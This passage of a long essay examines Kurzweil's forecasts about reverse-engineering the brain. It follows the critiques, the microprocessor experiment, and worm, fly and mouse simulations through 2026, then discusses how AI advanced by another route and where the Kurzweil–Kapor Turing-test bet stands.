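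Kurzweil estimated that a functional simulation of the brain would need 10¹³ bits of memory, or about 1.25 trillion bytes. That is 50,000 times his figure of 25 million bytes for the brain's design, which suggests how much experience adds. He could fairly reply that an AI system can learn too, so its builders need to copy only the brain's learning methods, a much smaller task. But neuroscientists study brains that have already learned, so they would have to separate the learning methods from everything those methods have produced.

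Novella thought Myers was too harsh but sided more with him than with Kurzweil. He also objected to Kurzweil's argument from repetition in the brain. Kurzweil had said that the cerebellum repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times (he later lowered this to 300 million). Novella accepted that modules repeat, but each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body, and these may matter. The repetition is simplest in regions such as the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that corresponds to the visual field. Novella considered such regions the easiest to reverse-engineer, and said nobody knew how hard the regions for abstract thought would be.

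### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had already paid for a large brain research institute when he joined the dispute. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, and Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reproduces long passages from both articles. Allen and Greaves argued against the 2045 date for the Singularity, but if they were right about how slowly knowledge of the brain grows, the 2029 date is even less likely.

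Their argument runs as follows:

1. The law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. It describes past progress and will hold until it stops holding.
2. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster computers, and running existing software faster won't produce it.
3. The software could come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from AI research that ignores the brain.
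4. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of neuroscience. But breakthroughs in neuroscience come irregularly, and each advance tends to uncover more complexity.
5. Duplicating a brain requires knowledge of how its parts behave, and researchers have little of it.
6. AI research was far from human-level software in 2011 and was not improving exponentially.

Allen and Greaves called the obstacle in step 4 the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and must extend their theories in more complicated ways. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which Allen and Greaves contrasted the brain with a computer's billions of identical transistors. Evolution and the environment have refined each brain circuit individually, they wrote, so understanding the brain's structure "is getting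 harder as we learn more".

On step 5, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as saying that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also need to know how everything works together. Step 6 has held up worst, since AI has improved enormously without an account of how the brain works.

Novella had described something like the complexity brake a year earlier. He wrote that sequencing the genome suited exponential forecasts because the last tenth of the work was no harder than the first. With other problems, he argued, each improvement takes much more effort than the one before, which can cancel out the gains from better tools. His example was speech recognition, where accuracy had improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Deep learning weakened that example by making speech recognition much more accurate within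 a few years. A new method can evidently overcome this kind of slowdown, at least in engineering.

The number of possible interactions among a system's parts grows far faster than the number of parts. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports an estimate by Christof Koch, then the chief scientist of Allen's institute, that working through the interactions among the two million neurons of a visual cortex would take about ten million years, even with the speed of analysis growing in line with Moore's law. But Koch also thought that if the parts form modules that mostly work independently, researchers can study one module at a time. For example, a system of 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groupings, while 100 separate modules of ten parts have only about 100,000 in total. How much complexity slows the research therefore depends heavily on how modular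 the brain is, and Kurzweil thought it was very modular.

### Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves

Kurzweil answered the objection that his law isn't a physical law by saying that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from many unpredictable events. Nobody can predict where one gas molecule will go, but the pressure of the gas is easy to predict. He thought research projects were similarly predictable in aggregate. The comparison is weak because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its molecules, but nobody has derived a rate of discovery from the statistics of research projects. The regularity he had in mind was also in price-performance and capacity, which don't measure understanding.

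He was more convincing about the claim that evolution has refined every circuit individually. Kurzweil said that this would take hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information. A rough calculation supports him. Picking out one of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take:

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 460 trillion bytes

The genome is far too small to hold a separate design for each circuit, so the brain must build most of its wiring from repeated patterns. However, Allen and Greaves had written that both evolution and the environment refine the circuits. Circuits that start from the same pattern can still end up different after years of experience.

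Kurzweil used the pancreas again to answer the complexity brake, arguing that researchers can study one islet cell thoroughly, work out its basic function, and apply that to the whole group. This is a good reply to the view that a model must include all known detail, but it doesn't address the claim that discovering the function gets slower, which Allen and Greaves needed for their conclusion about dates.

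The two sides mostly agreed about duplicating the brain. Kurzweil wrote that he did not propose to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks such a copy could work, pointed this out in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* ("ems" is his word for emulated brains). The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast understanding of the brain grows, as AI Impacts also concluded.

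Neither side measured progress in understanding the brain. Myers complained in 2010 that Kurzweil gave no figure for how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how quickly they were learning it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) makes a similar criticism of Allen and Greaves, whose claims about slow progress were only qualitative. Even if progress is slow and much remains to be learned, scientists might still reach a particular point by 2045. But the missing measurement weakens Kurzweil's case more, because predicting a date depends on an estimate of the rate of progress more than doubting the prediction does.

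### More data, but how much more insight?

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepted Kurzweil's exponential trends for computers, scanners and DNA sequencing. Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, doubted that nanobots could move through tightly packed brain tissue without damaging it, but he saw getting from data to understanding as the central problem. He wrote that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight", and that insight was growing linearly.

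Linden's main example was the human genome. The sequence is very useful to biologists, but nobody could tell from it what makes humans unique or how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. Linden thought that the most important recent ideas in genetics, such as how chemical tags on DNA switch genes off, had come mostly from small projects. He made a similar point about the Allen Brain Atlas, a map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, which he said had given researchers few sudden insights. He expected science to solve the brain's mysteries eventually, but later than Kurzweil predicted.

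Nobody has a unit of insight, so calling its growth "linear" is no better grounded in measurement than Kurzweil's "exponential". Linden's examples still show that a large increase in data can leave the main questions open. Konrad Kording, who had tracked the growth in the number of neurons recorded at once, expected this to become normal. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), he predicted that advances in molecular biology could eventually move the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it.

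Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what would happen if data were unlimited. They applied common methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Hobbyists had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors, much as researchers trace neurons in a connectome. The resulting simulation let Jonas and Kording record every transistor and disable any of them. They treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

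Engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with parts such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would produce this explanation.

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of the groups made sense, such as transistors that store a state. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it computes.
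- **Damage.** Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. About 1,560 were necessary for all three games and a similar number for none, while 186 were necessary for exactly one game. A careless researcher might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", when in fact these parts do simple general jobs such as addition.
- **Tuning.** Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. In neuroscience this could suggest that they represent brightness. None of the five examples shown had any direct role in it.
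- **Regional activity.** Averaging activity over patches of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between patches found some real connections and missed others, including the effect of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers.
- **Whole-chip recording.** Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns revealed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but they don't reveal the cycle of instructions.

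The result bears on Kurzweil's comparison with circuit designers because the 6502 has the kind of short, high-level description he expected to find for brain regions, yet standard methods did not recover it even with complete data. Designers have that description because they started from it and chose the transistors to fit, while neuroscientists have to work it out from the parts.

The chip was also easier to understand than a brain in several ways. It has a few thousand parts of one type that behave predictably, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neurons with random variation in their behaviour. But the test was harsh in other ways. Jonas and Kording used what they called a naive version of the methods, and they could not run special programs to isolate one operation, such as addition. They thought such experiments would have helped. They thought better theories would have helped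 too, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They blamed the approaches neuroscientists were using and did not conclude that the brain is beyond understanding.

Their simulation also complicates the claim, shared by Kurzweil and his critics, that nobody can copy a system without understanding it. The hobbyists' wiring map was enough to run the games, and a programmer could build such a simulation without knowing what an adder is. But this worked because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and a connectome doesn't include that information about neurons.

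*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes artificial networks as a test case closer to the brain. These networks learn their own methods, so they may work in ways that no engineer would have chosen. Tools checked only on systems with simple, known designs may end up finding only simple designs. If extensive study produced no simplified account of how artificial networks work, neuroscientists would have reason to doubt Kurzweil's assumption that one exists for the brain.

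Other fields with fast-growing data have had the same difficulty. *A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 review of methods that measure gene activity in individual cells, compares its field to the microprocessor experiment. Biologists have learned a great deal about development and disease from these methods, but in many cases they still can't satisfactorily explain how genes control one another.

Large brain datasets have brought some understanding too. In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues studied the MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex and found that neurons responding to similar visual features are more likely to connect than their positions alone would predict. This holds across layers and areas of the cortex. Smaller experiments had already found this tendency within one area, so the new data mainly showed that it is general. A wiring rule like this would help someone build a model of the visual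 cortex, but it is far less complete than the few formulas that describe a multiplier.

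## Working models of brains since 2005, and AI's separate route

In 2005 Kurzweil counted a couple of dozen models of brain regions and took them as proof that working models follow quickly once the data exist. The most detailed was the University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum. A program connected its neurons through 300,000 synapses, placed at random within rules taken from anatomy. The researchers then ran a classic learning experiment on the simulation, pairing a tone with a puff of air to the eye. People learn to blink at the tone alone within 100 to 200 trials, and unlearn it if the puffs stop. Kurzweil reported that, after some tuning of its parameters, the simulation matched these results reasonably well, and that removing parts of it had effects similar to those of brain damage in rabbits.

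Watts's auditory model reproduced what each region does to a sound signal, without modeling individual neurons, and it could pick out one speaker from background noise. Kurzweil had less to report on regions further from the senses. He listed preliminary models of two of the 38 visual areas, and he called the cerebral cortex the least understood part of the brain.

Some of this work led to useful devices. Watts's company, Audience, sold noise-suppression chips for mobile phones. Ted Berger at the University of Southern California stimulated slices of rat hippocampus millions of times and put a mathematical model of the responses on a chip. In 2018 Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a later version of that model on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. The model predicted which firing pattern should accompany successful memorising, and stimulating the hippocampus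 with that pattern improved the patients' scores on memory tests by about 35 percent. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's functional approach, since the model doesn't represent the cells between input and output. However, the device assists the hippocampus rather than replacing it, and the model doesn't explain how the hippocampus stores a memory.

### Worms and flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest test of Kurzweil's claim that models soon follow data. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behavior.

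OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, combined the wiring diagram with a simulated body. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour), so the project had to infer other values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the neurons to the body, so it cannot react to touch or smell. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added feedback from the body to the neurons and reproduced the zigzag path of a real worm. These simulations still cannot learn, although real worms can learn to associate a smell with food.

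The wiring diagram leaves out a lot. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with. Recording is also hard, because a crawling worm bends so quickly that software loses track of its cells. Schons estimates that the best recordings capture about half the neurons for a few minutes.

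Kurzweil could reply that he promised models only once the necessary data were available, and that for the worm they never have been. That seems right, but it makes his forecast less useful, because in 2005 nobody knew which data would be necessary. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* argues that researchers finally have the tools to do so.

Fruit fly models have done better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult brain, based on the connectome from the same year. They used a very simple model neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires and resets if the charge reaches a threshold:

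τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. The strength of a connection was the number of synapses times one constant, positive for excitatory neurons and negative for inhibitory ones. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, much as in real flies. The model also identified neurons involved in grooming the antennae. These results are impressive for a model with almost no adjustable parameters. But Schons notes that most of the simulated brain was silent during these tests, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

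Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring differently, also in 2024. They built a network with the connections of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the unknown properties of its neurons. The responses of the simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is close to what Kurzweil had in mind, a working model of a brain region built soon after the scan. But the method required a good guess about what the region is for, and motion detection was a safe guess after decades of research on fly vision.

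In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a whole-brain fly model to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model uses the same simple kind of neuron and can't form memories. After the release of the male fly connectome in September, hobbyists published videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and trading Bitcoin (*Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists more). In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind such demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the projects whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained on one song, barely used its visual input and failed on other songs.

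Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model works like the animal. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the result walked very realistically. Worms don't have legs, so the wiring can't have contained a program for walking, but the trained network was able to make up for that. An embodied fly model therefore needs further tests, such as whether disabling a simulated neuron has the same effect as disabling the real one.

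### Mouse cortex and the Human Brain Project

The most successful models of the mouse brain learn from recordings of neural activity and don't use the wiring. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues, part of the MICrONS consortium, trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of eight mice as they watched films. Given a new video, the network predicts how the recorded neurons will respond. It also works for kinds of images that were not in the training data, such as moving dots, and needs only a little extra data to fit a new mouse. Researchers can run experiments on it that would take far too long on an animal. But the parts of the network don't correspond to the parts of the cortex, so researchers still have to work out why a neuron responds as it does, and they now have to do so for the network as well as the brain.

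The opposite approach is to simulate as many realistic cells as possible. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron was modeled as several compartments, and Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. No connectome of a mouse cortex exists, so the team generated the connections from statistics. The simulation also lacked plasticity, the changes in connections through which animals learn. It was a test of what the hardware can do, and nobody claimed that it reproduced sight or memory.

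Henry Markram tried the same approach much earlier and with far more publicity. His Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005, the year of Kurzweil's book. In 2009 he told a TED audience that if the project succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years. The European Union chose his plan for the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a budget of about a billion euros over ten years.

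The main scientific result came in 2015, when Markram and colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They reconstructed the shapes of real neurons, packed copies together in software, and placed synapses where the branches came close, keeping only enough to match measured averages. The simulated tissue reproduced several activity patterns from experiments without special tuning. No hologram appeared in 2019, and the simulations never approached the size of a whole rat brain, let alone a human one.

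In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviews the project while looking back at predictions that neuroscientists made in 2014. He blames Markram's overpromising and an unwieldy consortium of more than 100 institutions. The consortium removed Markram from the leadership in 2015 and shifted much of the effort to databases and software for other researchers. Mineault also thinks the purely computational plan was a mistake, because it depended on details of cells that nobody could yet measure and that the project never intended to measure. The journal eLife judged the results of even a recent large model from the collaboration to be solid, but said that a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

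The failure is stronger evidence against optimistic timetables than against Kurzweil's method. Kurzweil rejected simulating the brain from the bottom up without understanding it, and the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, whom Mineault quotes, criticised Markram's approach for much the same reason. The decade's successes were in collecting data. For instance, the Allen Institute delivered the atlases of cell types and connections it had planned in 2014. Mineault found that methods for analysing such data had mostly changed little, as Linden would have predicted.

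### Why a brain's worth of neurons is not a brain

Since 2005, computers have been able to simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. That October, Eugene Izhikevich finished a run with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, and the connections were random within broad anatomical rules. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking two minutes for each second of activity. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

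An MRI scan shows thick bundles of fibres, but not which neuron connects to which. People have similar bundles but very different memories, so a model wired from an MRI scan can't contain what its subject knows. The unknown parameters of each neuron are a bigger problem. Even a simple model neuron can have hundreds, such as how strong its synapses are and how quickly it recovers after firing, and a detailed one can have millions.

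Matching the recorded activity doesn't settle these parameters either. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a circuit in the crab's stomach with just three types of cell. They tried about 20 million combinations of settings, and more than 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different synapse strengths. A researcher who stopped at the first good match would probably have the wrong circuit, and might find out only when the model responded wrongly to a drug or an injury. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch neurons on and off, as well as recordings. They consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit than hardware, although large simulations also run short of memory and of bandwidth between chips.

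Kurzweil's functional simulation wouldn't need all of these settings, and a new project at Stanford is closer to his idea. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to scan about 100 people for 14,000 hours in total and train an AI model on the results. The scanning will take five years, until about 2031. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers in the first of ten rounds will watch and describe scenes while scanners record their brain activity. The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible and scientifically useful. Each point in such a scan averages over many thousands of neurons, so even if the plan works, the model could predict these averages and leave the mechanism unknown.

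### When experts expect an emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. They asked by which year somebody would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human, with responses indistinguishable from those of the original brain. The median answers were:

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
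| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Kurzweil expected successful uploading by the end of the 2030s, but the median survey respondent put the chance of uploading even a mouse by then at less than 10 percent. The survey's exact years deserve little weight, because only 7 percent of the computational neuroscientists and 12 percent of the memory researchers it reached replied, and they had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Most of them also have no special expertise in forecasting technology.

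People who work on emulation tend to be more optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is likely a few decades away, and Schons's estimate of the late 2040s is at the early end of that range. Zanichelli and colleagues focus more on the order of the work. They recommend first collecting complete data on worms, fish and flies, so that researchers can learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure, and then applying this to mammals, whose neurons are too numerous to record individually.

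In 2024 Kobayashi and colleagues extrapolated exponential trends in computing and brain measurement, as Kurzweil had, but with more recent data. They estimated that a cell-level simulation of the whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain later than that, well after Kurzweil's date of about 2029.

Kurzweil's 2029 date was for a functional simulation, so none of these dates can directly refute it. But he expected that simulation to come from understanding every brain region, and the models so far cover a few circuits, mostly in insects.

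### AI took a different route

Kurzweil considered the brain the best source for the software of intelligence, but not the only one. In 2005 he expected engineers to combine the brain's principles of operation with methods from other AI research and run these hybrids on computers faster than any brain. Nearly all of the methods used in AI software since then have come from the other AI research.

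A large language model starts as a network with random settings. Its developers show it trillions of words of text and repeatedly have it predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how every setting contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly. The developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and computer programs. None of these steps requires a brain scan, and human brains contribute only indirectly, because people wrote the text and gave many of the ratings.

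This method arguably owes a lot to neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the artificial neuron in 1943 as a simplified nerve cell. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network based on findings about the visual cortex of cats, and the networks that started the deep learning boom in 2012 descend from that design. In 2017 Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind described how their game-playing program learned by replaying stored experiences, an idea they traced partly to the hippocampus, which replays recent activity during rest.

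Some evidence also suggests that trained networks come to resemble brains. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that the internal activity of language models could predict brain responses to sentences, and that models better at guessing the next word predicted those responses better. Kurzweil could take this as support for his view that the neocortex runs one general learning method that engineers can reproduce without copying its biological details. But the resemblance may be shallower than it looks, because in 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data and found that simple features, such as sentence length and word position, explained much of the match.

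The argument against the view that AI drew heavily on neuroscience is that its key steps came from engineering. Google researchers designed the transformer, the network type behind today's language models, for machine translation. Francis Crick complained in 1989 that backpropagation was biologically unrealistic, and researchers still argue about whether the brain does anything like it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains despite the similar vocabulary, and Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out.

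Kurzweil's own theory of the neocortex also did poorly as a basis for engineering. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he argued that the neocortex works much like hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method he had used for speech recognition. Deep networks were already replacing that method when the book came out.

AI did borrow ideas from neuroscience, but the artificial neuron and Fukushima's layered design date from decades before 2005, and neither depended on the scanning trend that Kurzweil expected to supply the software. AI now helps neuroscience at least as much as neuroscience helps AI. Mineault credits advances in AI with part of the improvement in neuroscience's atlases, tools and models, and he warns that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. AI might therefore speed up the reverse-engineering of the brain, whereas Kurzweil expected the reverse-engineering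 to lead to AI. But AI can't do much to shorten the years it takes to scan volunteers or image tissue.

### The Turing test and the Kapor bet

By late 2026, leading AI models could often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Both are greater achievements than holding a conversation that passes for human.

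Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test in 2025. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young internet user, judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 passed this version of the test, but much of its success came from the persona, and five minutes leaves little time for difficult questions.

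In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass a harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. Under their rules, three judges interview one computer and three human "foils" for two hours each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

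The bet still appears to be open in December 2026. Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle it, because their conversations were 24 times shorter and they didn't use the ranking. A commercial chatbot might also fail because its makers train it to say that it is an AI, so somebody would have to prepare a model for the test.

AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil wrote an article explaining why he expected to win his bet with Kapor. A large part of his case was that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain and copy its methods. Kapor doubted that, and argued that a machine without a human body and human experience could not keep imitating a person under long questioning. Kurzweil now has a good chance of winning, but with a machine that learned from text instead of from a model of the brain.
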